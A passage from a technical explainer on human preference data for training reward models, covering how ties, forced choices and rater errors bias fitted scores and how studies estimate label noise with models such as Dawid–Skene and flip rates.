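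When a rater compares every pair in a set equally often, as in the invented dataset, the fitted scores from Davidson's model put the responses in the same order as a points table with two points for a win and one for a tie. This holds for any value of δ.

### Scores fitted to forced choices

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses Rao and Kupper's model to work out what happens when raters who would declare a tie have to choose. It assumes these raters pick each response half the time.

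Suppose A's true score is 1 higher than B's and θ is 2, so the threshold is ln 2, or 0.69. The rater picks A with probability σ(1 − 0.69) = 57.6% and B with probability σ(−1 − 0.69) = 15.5%. The other 26.9% of judgments are ties. If the rater has to choose, half of the ties go to A, which raises its share to 71.0%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels will estimate the gap as

ln(0.710/0.290) ≈ 0.90

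The labels therefore make the difference look about 10% smaller than it is. The next table compares this result with the one from Davidson's model for the same true gap of 1. Both models have parameters that make equally good responses tie a third of the time.

| | Rao–Kupper (θ = 2) | Davidson (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 57.6% | 50.6% |
| Tie | 26.9% | 30.7% |
| B preferred | 15.5% | 18.6% |
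| Fitted gap if ties are split evenly | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Fitted gap if ties are dropped | 1.31 | 1.00 |

The size of the bias depends heavily on which model is right. For close pairs, splitting the ties shrinks the estimated gap by a fraction equal to the tie rate under Davidson's model, but only by the square of the tie rate under Rao and Kupper's. If a third of comparisons are ties, the gap shrinks by a third under Davidson's model and by a ninth under Rao and Kupper's.

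Neither model predicts that forced choices will change which response scores higher. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, a developer could undo the bias by multiplying all the scores by a constant. The bias would be harder to correct if raters declared ties more readily on some kinds of prompt than on others. For example, if they were more likely to call two poems tied than two proofs, the same true gap would appear smaller for poems.

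Liu and colleagues' result also depends on raters flipping a coin when they would prefer to declare a tie. In Rao and Kupper's account, these raters still perceive a difference, but it is below their threshold. If they follow that impression when they have to choose, they will pick A whenever the perceived difference favours it. This happens with probability σ(1) = 73.1%, so the fitted gap is exactly 1 and there is no bias.

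In the worked case, raters who follow their impressions would pick A in about 58% of the ties, compared with 50% for raters who flip coins. Telling these rates apart would take a few hundred such choices. Until someone collects them, it is unclear whether forced choices bias the scores of real reward models in this way.

### Training on tied pairs

Two studies, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, tested ties in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Both used models that are small or old by current standards.

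Liu and colleagues first tried to correct the bias in an existing forced-choice dataset, Anthropic's early collection of human preferences. During training, they stretched each gap to reverse the shrinkage their formula predicts. With this correction, a very small model, Pythia-160M, agreed with more of the held-out labels.

| θ assumed in the correction | Agreement with held-out labels |
|---|---|
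| 1 (no correction) | 53.3% |
| 2 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% |

The correction makes gaps larger without changing their direction, and agreement depends only on direction, so this gain probably doesn't come from removing the bias. More likely, the correction changes how the model trains, much as requiring a minimum gap between the responses would.

The best value of θ is also hard to reconcile with the tie rates in the study. If θ were 5, equally good responses would tie two-thirds of the time, and responses with a gap of 3 would still tie 19% of the time. When Liu and colleagues asked two larger language models to find ties among the dataset's roughly 160,000 pairs, one found 847 and the other 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. So θ seems to have been a setting to tune for accuracy rather than an estimate of how often raters see ties.

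They then trained a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, on these machine-labelled ties. The version that recognised ties beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties in the training data grew. But ordinary DPO had to treat every tie as a preference for one response, so the comparison shows that doing this is harmful. It doesn't show whether training on ties is better than discarding them.

Chen and colleagues made that comparison for Chinese-to-English translation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the training data made translations worse with ordinary DPO, but not with versions of DPO based on Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's model. The best results from those versions were only about as good as those from the clear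 pairs alone.

The tie-aware versions reached this quality while staying closer to the original model, and they were better at recognising new ties. With the weakest of the three penalties tested for moving away from the original model, the Rao–Kupper version correctly classified 72% of held-out ties and 75% of clear pairs. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 33% of the ties and 87% of the clear pairs, because it tended to predict a firm preference between two nearly equal translations.

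Neither study used ties declared by people. Chen and colleagues treated translations with similar automatic scores as ties, but a human reader could still have strongly preferred one.

### Four ways to ask the question

Developers can choose between several designs, which record equal responses differently.

| Design | What the rater records for equal responses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A guess | The guess looks like a preference |
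| Tie option | A tie | Raters can use it to save effort |
| Strength scale with no midpoint | "Slightly better", in either direction | Guesses mix with real slight preferences |
| Tie first, then a lean | A tie and a guess | Tied pairs need a second question |

A developer can keep the most information by letting raters call a tie, then asking those who do which response they lean toward. Liu and colleagues use this sequence to define how data with ties relates to data without them, but a developer could also use it to collect labels. If 36% of the pairs in the invented dataset were ties, the follow-up would add 1,080 short questions. The developer could then ignore the tie labels to recover a forced-choice dataset, or ignore the leans to fit a model with ties.

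*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a strength scale with no tie option. Raters marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and could reject a pair only if both responses were too poor to compare. Leaving out ties was meant to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences.

Three to five raters labelled most pairs, scoring each from −3 to 3 with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped 10% of pairs because even these answers were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. Among pairs that passed the check on spread, an average that rounded to zero means that raters split between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other,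 so averaging produced ties even though raters could not choose them.

This procedure does not catch every tie. Suppose all the raters are guessing, and each picks a response at random to call "slightly better". With three raters, the answers split 75% of the time, and the average rounds to zero. With four, the average rounds to zero only when the raters split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time. With five, at least three raters must give the same answer, so the three most similar answers are always identical, and the pair enters the training data as if all the raters had agreed.

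The same problem affects one of the study's arguments for comparisons over ratings. Raters had also scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Among pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a finer distinction than the scores could express. That may be right, but guessing alone would produce a consistent preference in 25% of pairs with three raters, 62.5% with four and 100% with five. To support their interpretation, the researchers would need to compare the 45.5% with the rate expected from guessing, given how many raters judged each pair.

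As in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, removing disagreements helps explain why weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.878 for the final data.

The strength of each preference was still useful in training. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This raised a reward model's score on RewardBench from 91.5 to 92.7. One plausible reason is that guesses gather in the "slightly better" category, where they have a third of the weight of a "much better" label. Requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences produced no improvement in the same comparison.

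### The case against a tie option

A tie is the quickest answer for a rater who doesn't want to read two long responses. Raters may also differ widely in what they count as a tie. In Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts compared Chinese paintings and could choose either painting or a tie. At least one expert never chose a tie, while the expert who chose it most often did so in 25.7% of judgments.

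Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But the experts judged different categories of painting in groups of five, and some groups may have had harder comparisons. Frequent ties also leave fewer decisions for constructing an expert's ranking, which could lower even a careful expert's agreement with the consensus.

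Raters can look less reliable than they are when some declare ties more often than others. Suppose two raters would always pick the same response if they had to choose, but one never declares a tie and the other declares one on 26% of pairs. Their labels match on only 74% of pairs, although they never choose opposite responses. Analysts should therefore report opposite choices separately from pairs on which only one rater declares a tie.

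To find raters who use ties to save effort, a developer can include some pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer and an irrelevant one. A rater who calls many of these pairs ties is probably not reading them. A high tie rate on ordinary pairs is weaker evidence of carelessness, because the responses may be close in quality.

Some testing standards exclude ties. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) note that a "no preference" option departs from ISO 5495, a standard for paired comparisons in sensory testing. They add that researchers still debate the option's effects, but that it tends to make results more precise.

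In one study, 92 listeners compared recordings processed by four systems that remove background noise. In one task, they heard three recordings, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, they heard two recordings and could choose either one or "no preference". They stated a preference 68% of the time.

These two figures look similar, but the 70% includes lucky guesses. If listeners heard the difference in a share x of trials and guessed in the rest, then

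x + (1 − x)/3 = 0.70

This gives x = 55%, which is lower than the 68% of trials in which listeners stated a preference. Some listeners may have guessed even though they could decline to choose. Listeners may also have noticed more differences in the preference task, since comparing two recordings is easier than finding the odd one out of three.

When listeners could choose a tie, they stated a preference between one pair of systems in only 51% of trials, and neither system was clearly ahead. A forced choice would probably have produced a nearly even split too, but it would not have shown that listeners had no preference in about half of the trials. The developer of a speech system would want to know whether listeners disagree or have no preference.

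### Does forcing a choice make answers less consistent?

Results from language model judges appear to favour forced choice. Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Max, a 2025 model, to compare seven responses to each question. Across five sets of questions, their measure of contradiction ranged from 64% to 75% without a tie option and from 72% to 80% with one. Adding the tie option raised the average from 68% to 77%.

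This measure is the share of responses that belong to any cycle, including one that passes through ties, not the share of triads that are circular. One surprising answer can therefore have a very large effect. If the seven responses form a perfect ranking except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to a cycle and the measure is 100%.

The measure also counts "A equals B, B equals C, A beats C" as a contradiction, although a judge who can't detect small differences would give those answers if only the gap between A and C were large enough to notice. Offering ties makes this pattern more common, so the measure can rise even if the judge is just as coherent. The version without a tie option also contained ties, because the researchers recorded one whenever swapping the order changed the winner. A better comparison would count only strict cycles and adjust for how the tie rate affects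 the number expected by chance.

Simply comparing human raters with and without a tie option can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the guessing explanation is correct for the invented dataset. Raters with a tie option would declare ties on 36% of pairs and never reverse their choices on the rest, while raters without one would reverse on 18% of all pairs. The tie option would appear to eliminate inconsistency only because it removed the pairs on which raters guess.

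A fair experiment would randomly assign raters to two groups. One group would make forced choices, and the other could declare a tie but would then have to state a lean. Both groups would judge the same pairs twice, and the researchers would compare how often each group reversed its choices, counting a lean as a choice. If both groups reversed on 18% of pairs, forcing a choice would only reveal existing indifference. If the forced-choice group reversed more often, including on pairs that the other group found easy, forcing would be making raters less careful.

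None of the studies of ties described here ran this experiment. Zhao and colleagues repeated some comparisons, and their experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. However, every expert had a tie option, so there was no forced-choice group for comparison. Flanigan and Si cite earlier work in which people found moral comparisons difficult or gave unstable answers. This suggests forced answers can be unreliable, but a question can also be difficult when people don't have to answer it.

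### Conflicts that a single score hides

Flanigan and Si argue that forced comparisons lose information even when people answer them carefully. In their model, a person has several priorities, which may favour different options. The person is in conflict if some strong priorities favour one option and others favour the alternative. The person is indifferent if none of the priorities gives much reason to choose.

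They show that Bradley–Terry and similar models describe the special case in which only the difference between two scores matters. Suppose a rater's priorities add up to 5 points in favour of the honest review of the novel and 5 in favour of the encouraging one. For two similar greetings, both totals are 0. Both differences are zero, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either response in each pair.

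Developers need to know whether a rater finds two responses equally good or is torn between them. A user will not mind which of two equally good greetings they receive, but if one review is honest and the other is kind, they will lose something important with either. A third review that is both honest and kind could be much better. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I'm torn" would help developers find the prompts that need a better response.

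Flanigan and Si tested the value of letting people report indecision, using a program that chose which comparisons to show a simulated person. In some runs, the person had to choose and settled difficult cases at random, with a bias, or by a fixed order of priorities, while the program assumed ordinary noise. This made the program's estimates much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. In other runs, the person could report indecision, and the program needed considerably fewer comparisons. A single "can't decide" option helped even though it did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

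The saving makes sense because a guess about a balanced pair carries almost no information. Estimating a near-even split to within five percentage points takes about 400 independent forced choices, but one honest report of indecision suggests that the pair is close to balanced. The benefit could be smaller with real raters, who may report indecision to save effort, which simulated people do not do.

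Some priorities concern a chatbot's answers as a whole. For example, a person may want its political answers to be balanced overall, without requiring any particular answer to favour one side. Their choice between two responses to a single prompt would then depend on how the chatbot answers the other prompts. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be inferred from separate pairwise comparisons. They propose asking people to describe their priorities directly, in writing or through structured questions, and using those descriptions to interpret the comparisons.

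## Estimating error rates with statistical models

Repeated comparisons and tie options require new labels, and many preference datasets are already finished. A statistical model can estimate error rates from the existing labels, but this requires assumptions about how raters make mistakes. Those assumptions can be weakest when several raters have labelled each pair.

### Three raters and no answer key

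Two raters disagree on 26% of shared pairs in the invented dataset. Even if every pair has one true answer, error rates of 10% and 20% fit that figure just as well as a rate of 15.4% for both raters. A third rater adds two more disagreement rates, which is enough to estimate each rater's error rate. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for this in 1979.

Suppose a third rater labels the 300 shared pairs. All three raters agree on 195 of them. Rater 1 stands alone on 27 pairs, rater 2 on 51 and rater 3 on 27. One round of Dawid–Skene estimation then has four steps:

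1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate from that guess. Rater 1 contradicts the majority on 27 of 300 pairs (9%), rater 2 on 17% and rater 3 on 9%.
3. Use the error rates to reweight the answers. Where rater 1 stands alone, either rater 1 is wrong and the others are right (0.09 × 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.068), or rater 1 is right and the others are wrong (0.91 × 0.17 × 0.09 = 0.014). The majority is therefore right with probability 0.068/0.082, or 83%. It is also right 83% of the time where rater 3 stands alone, 95% where rater 2 does, and 99.8% where all three agree.
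4. Estimate the error rates again, using these probabilities instead of the simple majority. Rater 2's rate rises to 19.4%, and the other two rise to 9.9%.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 brings the rates to 10%, 20% and 10%. Majority vote gave lower figures because it counts two raters as right when they make the same mistake.

If each rater is equally accurate whichever response is better, a formula gives the same result without any rounds:

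(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

If three raters make errors independently, (1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃), where e₁ is rater 1's error rate and d₁₂ is the share of pairs on which raters 1 and 2 disagree. Raters 1 and 3 disagree on 18% of pairs, and rater 2 disagrees with each of them on 26%. The right-hand side is therefore 0.48 × 0.64 / 0.48 = 0.64, so e₁ is 10%.

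The full method lets a rater's accuracy depend on the true answer. It gives each rater an error table, with a row for each true answer and a column for each recorded one. A rater who favors the left position might be right on 95% of pairs when the better response is on the left, but on only 80% when it is on the right. If raters can declare ties, the table has three rows and three columns.

### When raters share a mistake

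Dawid–Skene estimation assumes that every pair has one true answer, so it counts real differences in preference as errors. Rater 2's estimated error rate would also be 20% if they made errors on only 10% of pairs, like the others, but held the opposite preference on one pair in eight (0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.20). As with two raters, distinguishing carelessness from different taste requires repeated comparisons.

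The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose raters 1 and 2 always pick the longer response, which is worse on 20% of pairs. Rater 3 judges by quality but errs at random on 10% of pairs. Raters 1 and 2 always agree, and rater 3 disagrees with them on 26% of pairs (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

| Rater | True error rate | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
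| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% |

When other raters share a bias, the most accurate rater can look the worst, and further rounds don't correct this. Disagreement rates among three raters can't reveal the shared bias, because three error rates can reproduce any such set of three disagreement rates. Four raters produce six disagreement rates, which four error rates usually can't match if some of the raters share a bias.

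Raters can also make the same mistakes because some pairs are hard for everyone. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, tried to separate shared difficulty from shared taste. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of crystals, choosing the one with the flatter electronic band, a feature linked to magnetism and superconductivity. The researchers compared these choices with a numerical flatness score. If the score were always correct and the experts erred independently, two experts who each contradicted it on 20% of pairs would disagree with each other on 32%. Of the 45 pairings of experts, 44 disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicted.

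That count is weak evidence, because simulated experts who had only the difficulty of the pairs in common reached it in 4–9% of runs. The size of the shortfall is better evidence. It averaged 7.5 percentage points among pairs of similar difficulty, compared with 3.6 in the simulations, and none of the 400 runs produced one as large. The experts seem to have shared a standard that the score doesn't capture, but some of the effect may come from the display, which showed them a wider range of energies than the score used. Without a score for comparison, Dawid–Skene estimation would treat whatever the experts shared as the truth.

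### Estimating error from an agreement rate

Many datasets come with an agreement rate but no individual labels. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, show how to turn agreement into an error rate by assuming that all raters have the same symmetric error table, that their errors are independent, and that the share of each true answer is known. Random left–right order satisfies the last condition, because the better response is then on the left half the time. With two possible answers, their method reduces to the formula for repeated comparisons, with disagreement between raters in place of reversals. In terms of kappa, it is

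e = (1 − √κ) / 2

Raters in the invented dataset disagree 26% of the time (a kappa of 0.48), which gives an error rate of 15.4% under the formula. The estimate from repeated labels was 10%. The formula gives a higher rate because it counts stable disagreement between raters as error.

People sometimes mistake the disagreement rate for the share of wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between the raters who judged responses for InstructGPT. Under Bucarelli and colleagues' assumptions, the resulting 27% disagreement rate corresponds to an error rate of 16%.

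### Dawid–Skene estimation in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid–Skene estimation to two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 comparisons. They allowed ties, so each rater's table has three rows, and they measured reliability as the average chance of a correct answer across those rows. Average reliability was 0.65 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. This scale counts a tie as an error when one response is better, and a rater whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores 0.33, compared with 0.50 when ties aren't allowed, so these figures don't mean that over a third of the labels are wrong.

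The method classified 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each under ordinary vote counting. Huang and colleagues dropped those pairs and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. This raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B, trained on MultiPref with DPO, from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 35.8%. Dropping the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence gave 36.1%, so the gain probably came from more than removing doubtful pairs. However, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, falling from 78.2% to 77.1%.

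On MultiPref, the raters with reliability scores below 0.4 were mostly people who had labelled very few pairs, so their scores are weak evidence of how careful they were. A common remedy is to pull such estimates towards the average for all raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. If some positions in the label order occur mainly on pairs that needed extra raters, low scores for those positions could reflect harder pairs rather than worse labels.

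Huang and colleagues argue that their scores already account for difficulty. The tie category accounts for it only in part, because a rater has the same error table for every pair with the same true answer. Bucarelli and colleagues describe a later model, GLAD (2009), that estimates each item's difficulty and each rater's ability.

### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so there are no other raters to compare it with. A reward model's scores can take their place. If the scores strongly favour response A and the label favours B, the label may be a mistake. But a Bradley–Terry rater sometimes picks the lower-scoring response without making a slip, so the analysis needs to separate slips from ordinary variation. The flip model does this by adding one number, the flip rate ε:

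p = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(score gap)

When the score gap r(A) − r(B) is 2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A is labeled as preferred 88.1% of the time. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, that chance falls to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.881 = 80.5%. At this flip rate, it can't rise above 90%, however large the gap.

The flip rate is not the same as the error rate from repeated comparisons. Three raters could all reverse on 18% of repeats in the invented dataset and still have different flip rates:

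- A rater with firm preferences who slips on 10% of pairs has an ε of 10%.
- A rater who guesses on 36% of pairs and never slips has an ε of zero, because the guesses fall on pairs with no score gap.
- A Bradley–Terry rater whose four responses are 1.52 apart also has an ε of zero.

Analysts can estimate the flip rate ε only if they assume it is below one half. A flip rate of 90% with every score gap reversed predicts the same labels as a flip rate of 10%, so analysts can't tell from the labels alone whether most of them are correct or most are flipped. At exactly 50%, the labels are random and carry no information about the scores.

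The model can also estimate how likely it is that a particular label was flipped. Suppose the flip rate ε is 10% and the scores give the labeled choice only a 10% chance. The label could be an honest but unlikely choice (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or a flip of the likely choice (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), so the two explanations are equally probable. *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats this calculation during training. It weights each label by its chance of being correct, updates the model, and then sets each rater's reliability (1 − ε) to the average weight of that rater's labels. Crowd-BT (2013) estimated item scores and rater reliability together in a similar way.

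Cao and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the true reliability from any starting value, provided that the model's probabilities are exactly right and not all of them are 50%. When they added noise to copies of UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct, the estimates closely followed the actual reliability. The datasets in their main training runs didn't identify raters, so the researchers treated all the labels as the work of one rater. In these runs, the results depended on the starting value. One model's length-adjusted win rate was 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9, but about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. If the procedure had reached the true reliability early in training, this choice should have mattered much less, so the starting value seems to have worked partly as a setting to tune.

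### Why widely separated pairs matter

A low score scale can look like a high flip rate. When gaps are small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, and the flip model becomes

p ≈ ½ + (1 − 2ε) × gap / 4

Randomly flipping 10% of labels multiplies the slope of the preference probability curve by 0.8 where the score gap between responses is near zero. Multiplying every score by 0.8 has the same effect there, so the two explanations can be told apart only from pairs with large score gaps.

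| Score gap | 10% flips | No flips, scores multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| 6 | 89.8% | 99.2% |

Telling the two columns apart at the usual 95% standard would take nearly two million labels at a gap of 0.5, but only about 70 at a gap of 4. Even a large dataset of near ties therefore provides almost no information about ε. Adding some pairs with an obvious winner would help more than adding thousands of ordinary pairs, provided that raters are as careful on the obvious pairs as on the rest.

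The opposite error is a score scale that is fitted extremely large. Every gap between scores then becomes so large that any label against the higher-scoring response has to count as a flip. Okabe and colleagues prevent this with a prior, a starting assumption about plausible values, which pulls the scale towards a reasonable size. The weaker the evidence from widely separated pairs, the more the estimated flip rate depends on the prior.

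### Estimating flips on held-out pairs

A reward model that has memorised mistaken labels gives them high probabilities, so the flip model identifies few of them as flipped. If the reward model fits every label perfectly, the estimated flip rate is zero.

Okabe and colleagues keep memorised labels from lowering the estimated flip rate by dividing their comparisons into five groups, with all the labels for one comparison in the same group. They fit the scores on four groups, estimate the flip rate on the fifth, and rotate until every group has been held out once. In one test on part of their data, the estimate was 6.8% on the training pairs and 30.4% on held-out pairs, which shows how much memorising can lower it. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true rate, because this test used an approximate method of calculating score gaps that overstated flips by about 20 percentage points elsewhere.

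Using held-out pairs can instead overestimate the flip rate. If the reward model confidently puts a pair in the wrong order, a correct label looks like a flip. Suppose 5% of labels are flipped and, independently, the reward model is confidently wrong on 10% of pairs. The labels will contradict its scores on 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of pairs, and the estimated flip rate will be close to 14%.

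Okabe and colleagues checked their estimator on 2,714 comparisons labelled by the flatness score. They knew the answers to these comparisons, and they reversed a known share of the labels at random.

| Labels reversed | Estimate with exact score gaps | Estimate with approximate gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

With exact gaps, the estimates were accurate at low flip rates but almost eight points too high at 20%, possibly because a reward model trained on more wrong labels makes more confident mistakes of its own. A misordered pair doesn't always inflate the estimate, though. On a separate set of computed labels with no flips, the reward model misordered 5.4% of held-out pairs, but the estimated flip rate was only 0.9%, presumably because most of those pairs were close.

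Identifying which labels had been reversed was much harder than estimating how many had been. When 5% of labels were reversed, the most suspicious labels were 6.6 times as likely to be reversed as a random label, so only about a third of them were wrong. The share was similar at higher reversal rates. Deleting the most suspicious labels would have discarded about two correct labels for every wrong one.

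On 3,504 expert labels, the estimate was 5.0%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The true uncertainty is larger, since the interval is calculated as if the fitted scores were exact and the comparisons independent. Okabe and colleagues compare this 5% with the 21% of expert votes that contradict the flatness score, and conclude that mistakes can't explain the disagreement. The comparison supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because the 5% covers only labels reversed regardless of the score gap, while the 21% also includes close calls, which the flip model treats as ordinary variation. The experts agreed with the flatness score more often when its two values were further apart, as expected if close calls played a part. The agreement among the ten experts is better evidence for a shared standard.

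### Checking against trusted labels

A small set of trusted labels makes it possible to estimate the error rate without separating flips from the score scale. Suppose a panel of careful raters relabels a random 150 pairs (5%) of the invented dataset. If 15 of the original labels differ from the panel's, the estimated error rate is 10%, with an interval from about 5% to 15%.

The panel can also measure errors in each direction. Suppose it prefers the left-hand response on 75 pairs and the right-hand response on another 75. If the original raters disagreed with the panel on 4 of the first group and 11 of the second, their error rates are about 5% and 15%, which suggests that they tend to favour the left-hand response. The confidence interval for the difference just includes zero, so the developer would need a larger sample to be sure.

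Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for every item, one for good responses labelled bad and one for bad responses labelled good. They point out that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate rates that vary from item to item. The flip model avoids this problem only by assuming the same rate for every pair. CleanRM instead estimates the rates by adjusting the noisy labels until they match the trusted labels of similar texts.

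In tests with 5% trusted labels, CleanRM predicted the clean labels of three datasets better than the alternatives did. On HelpSteer, it explained 34% of the variation in clean labels, compared with 10% for a version that used a single error rate. However, the researchers simulated the noise and made it vary from item to item, so a single rate was bound to do worse. The tests also covered labels for single responses rather than pairs.

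Methods that rely on trusted labels treat the panel's preferences as the truth. If the panel prefers short answers and the original raters prefer detailed ones, these methods will count the difference as noise. The sample must also be random. Pan and colleagues suggest targeted expert checks as one source of trusted labels, but if the experts mostly check labels that already look suspicious, a simple count will overstate the error rate.

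### Checking against a committee of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and flag the labels that most of them contradict. This assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated, so that the majority is usually right. The method needs no new human labels, but models trained on similar data often share biases.

Suppose every model in a committee always picks the longer response. Suppose also that the shorter response is better in 900 of the 3,000 pairs in the invented dataset, and that 10% of labels are wrong regardless of length. The committee would contradict 810 correct labels and 210 wrong ones. It would flag 34% of the dataset, although only about a fifth of the flagged labels are wrong, and it would miss 90 of the 300 mistakes. Because the models would agree on every pair, adding more models with the same bias would only make the result look more convincing.

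Even a capable model can disagree with reliable labels. Okabe and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 200 pairs that their ten experts had compared. On pairs where the experts had a majority and the model gave the same answer in both display orders, the model agreed with the majority 80% of the time. An audit that treated the model's disagreements as labeling errors would have marked the other 20% of those majority verdicts as noise.

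*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used a related method to estimate error rates in five common datasets. It ran Cleanlab, software that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
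| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These are shares of suspicious labels, not measured error rates. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset, has about 160,000 pairs, so the 321,600 samples appear to be single responses, two from each pair. When a good response loses to a better one, the label "rejected" would look wrong to a model that sees only the losing response, even though the rater made no mistake. This could account for much of the 39%. Online comments that lose a comparison in SHP may also be good.

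Cao and colleagues cite another estimate, that 20–40% of pairs in preference datasets are noisy. They count legitimate disagreement as noise because their method is designed to find one collective preference. Their range therefore isn't directly comparable to Okabe and colleagues' 5%, which covers only random reversals.

### Adding flips on purpose

Shen and colleagues instead reversed some of the training labels in four datasets and measured how much the resulting reward models deteriorated. The table shows how much of their best accuracy the models kept when 30% of the labels were reversed, across four old base models.

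| Dataset | Share of best accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79–93% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85–94% |
| LMSYS | 92–95% |
| UltraFeedback | 93–95% |

These percentages understate the damage because a coin flip is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, five points above chance.

As the researchers flipped more labels, the models' predictions moved towards 50%. This happened faster with HH-RLHF and LMSYS than with the other datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more noise to begin with. But they also found that the two responses in a pair are much more similar in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Small score gaps would start the predictions closer to 50% even if every label were correct. The flip model has the same problem distinguishing the scale of the scores from flipped labels.

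A researcher can't work out a dataset's original flip rate just by flipping more labels. Reversing a random share a of the labels changes a flip rate of ε to ε + a(1 − 2ε). When a is 30%, an original rate of 10% becomes 34%, and the margin of right over wrong labels shrinks from 80 to 32 percentage points. That 60% reduction would be the same from any other starting rate. To recover ε, a researcher would need to know how accurate the reward model would be at each level of noise, which also depends on the base model and the amount of data. On HH-RLHF, Llama2-7B kept 79% of its best accuracy, while a chat version already trained on part of that dataset kept 93%. Deliberate flips are more useful for testing an estimator, as Okabe and colleagues did, because the researcher knows exactly how many labels changed.

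### Choosing an estimate

| Available data | Suitable estimate | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more identified raters per pair, with many labels each | Dawid–Skene error rates | Raters who share a bias |
| Only an agreement rate or kappa | Bucarelli and colleagues' formula | Stable disagreement, which counts as error |
| One label per pair, with rater names | A flip rate for each rater, as in Cao and colleagues | Poorly calibrated scores, or raters with few labels |
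| One label per pair, with many large score gaps | One flip rate, estimated on held-out pairs | A wrong score scale, or confident mistakes by the reward model |
| One label per pair, mostly near ties | None from these labels alone; add repeats or obvious pairs | Almost any flip rate fits |
| A random sample with trusted labels | A direct count of errors in each direction | A panel whose tastes differ from the raters' |
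| Several reward models trained on different data | A list of labels for people to recheck, not an error rate | A taste the models share, such as length |
| Labels with known answers | Deliberate flips, to test an estimator | Real mistakes that aren't random |

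## Checking the stated preferences of a language model

Developers usually collect preference labels to learn which response is better, but an auditor who asks a language model whether it would rather receive a kayak or see global poverty fall wants to learn about the model itself. Human raters cannot supply trusted labels for that question, however careful they are, so the auditor can only check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other and with anything else the model does.

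### The utility-engineering study

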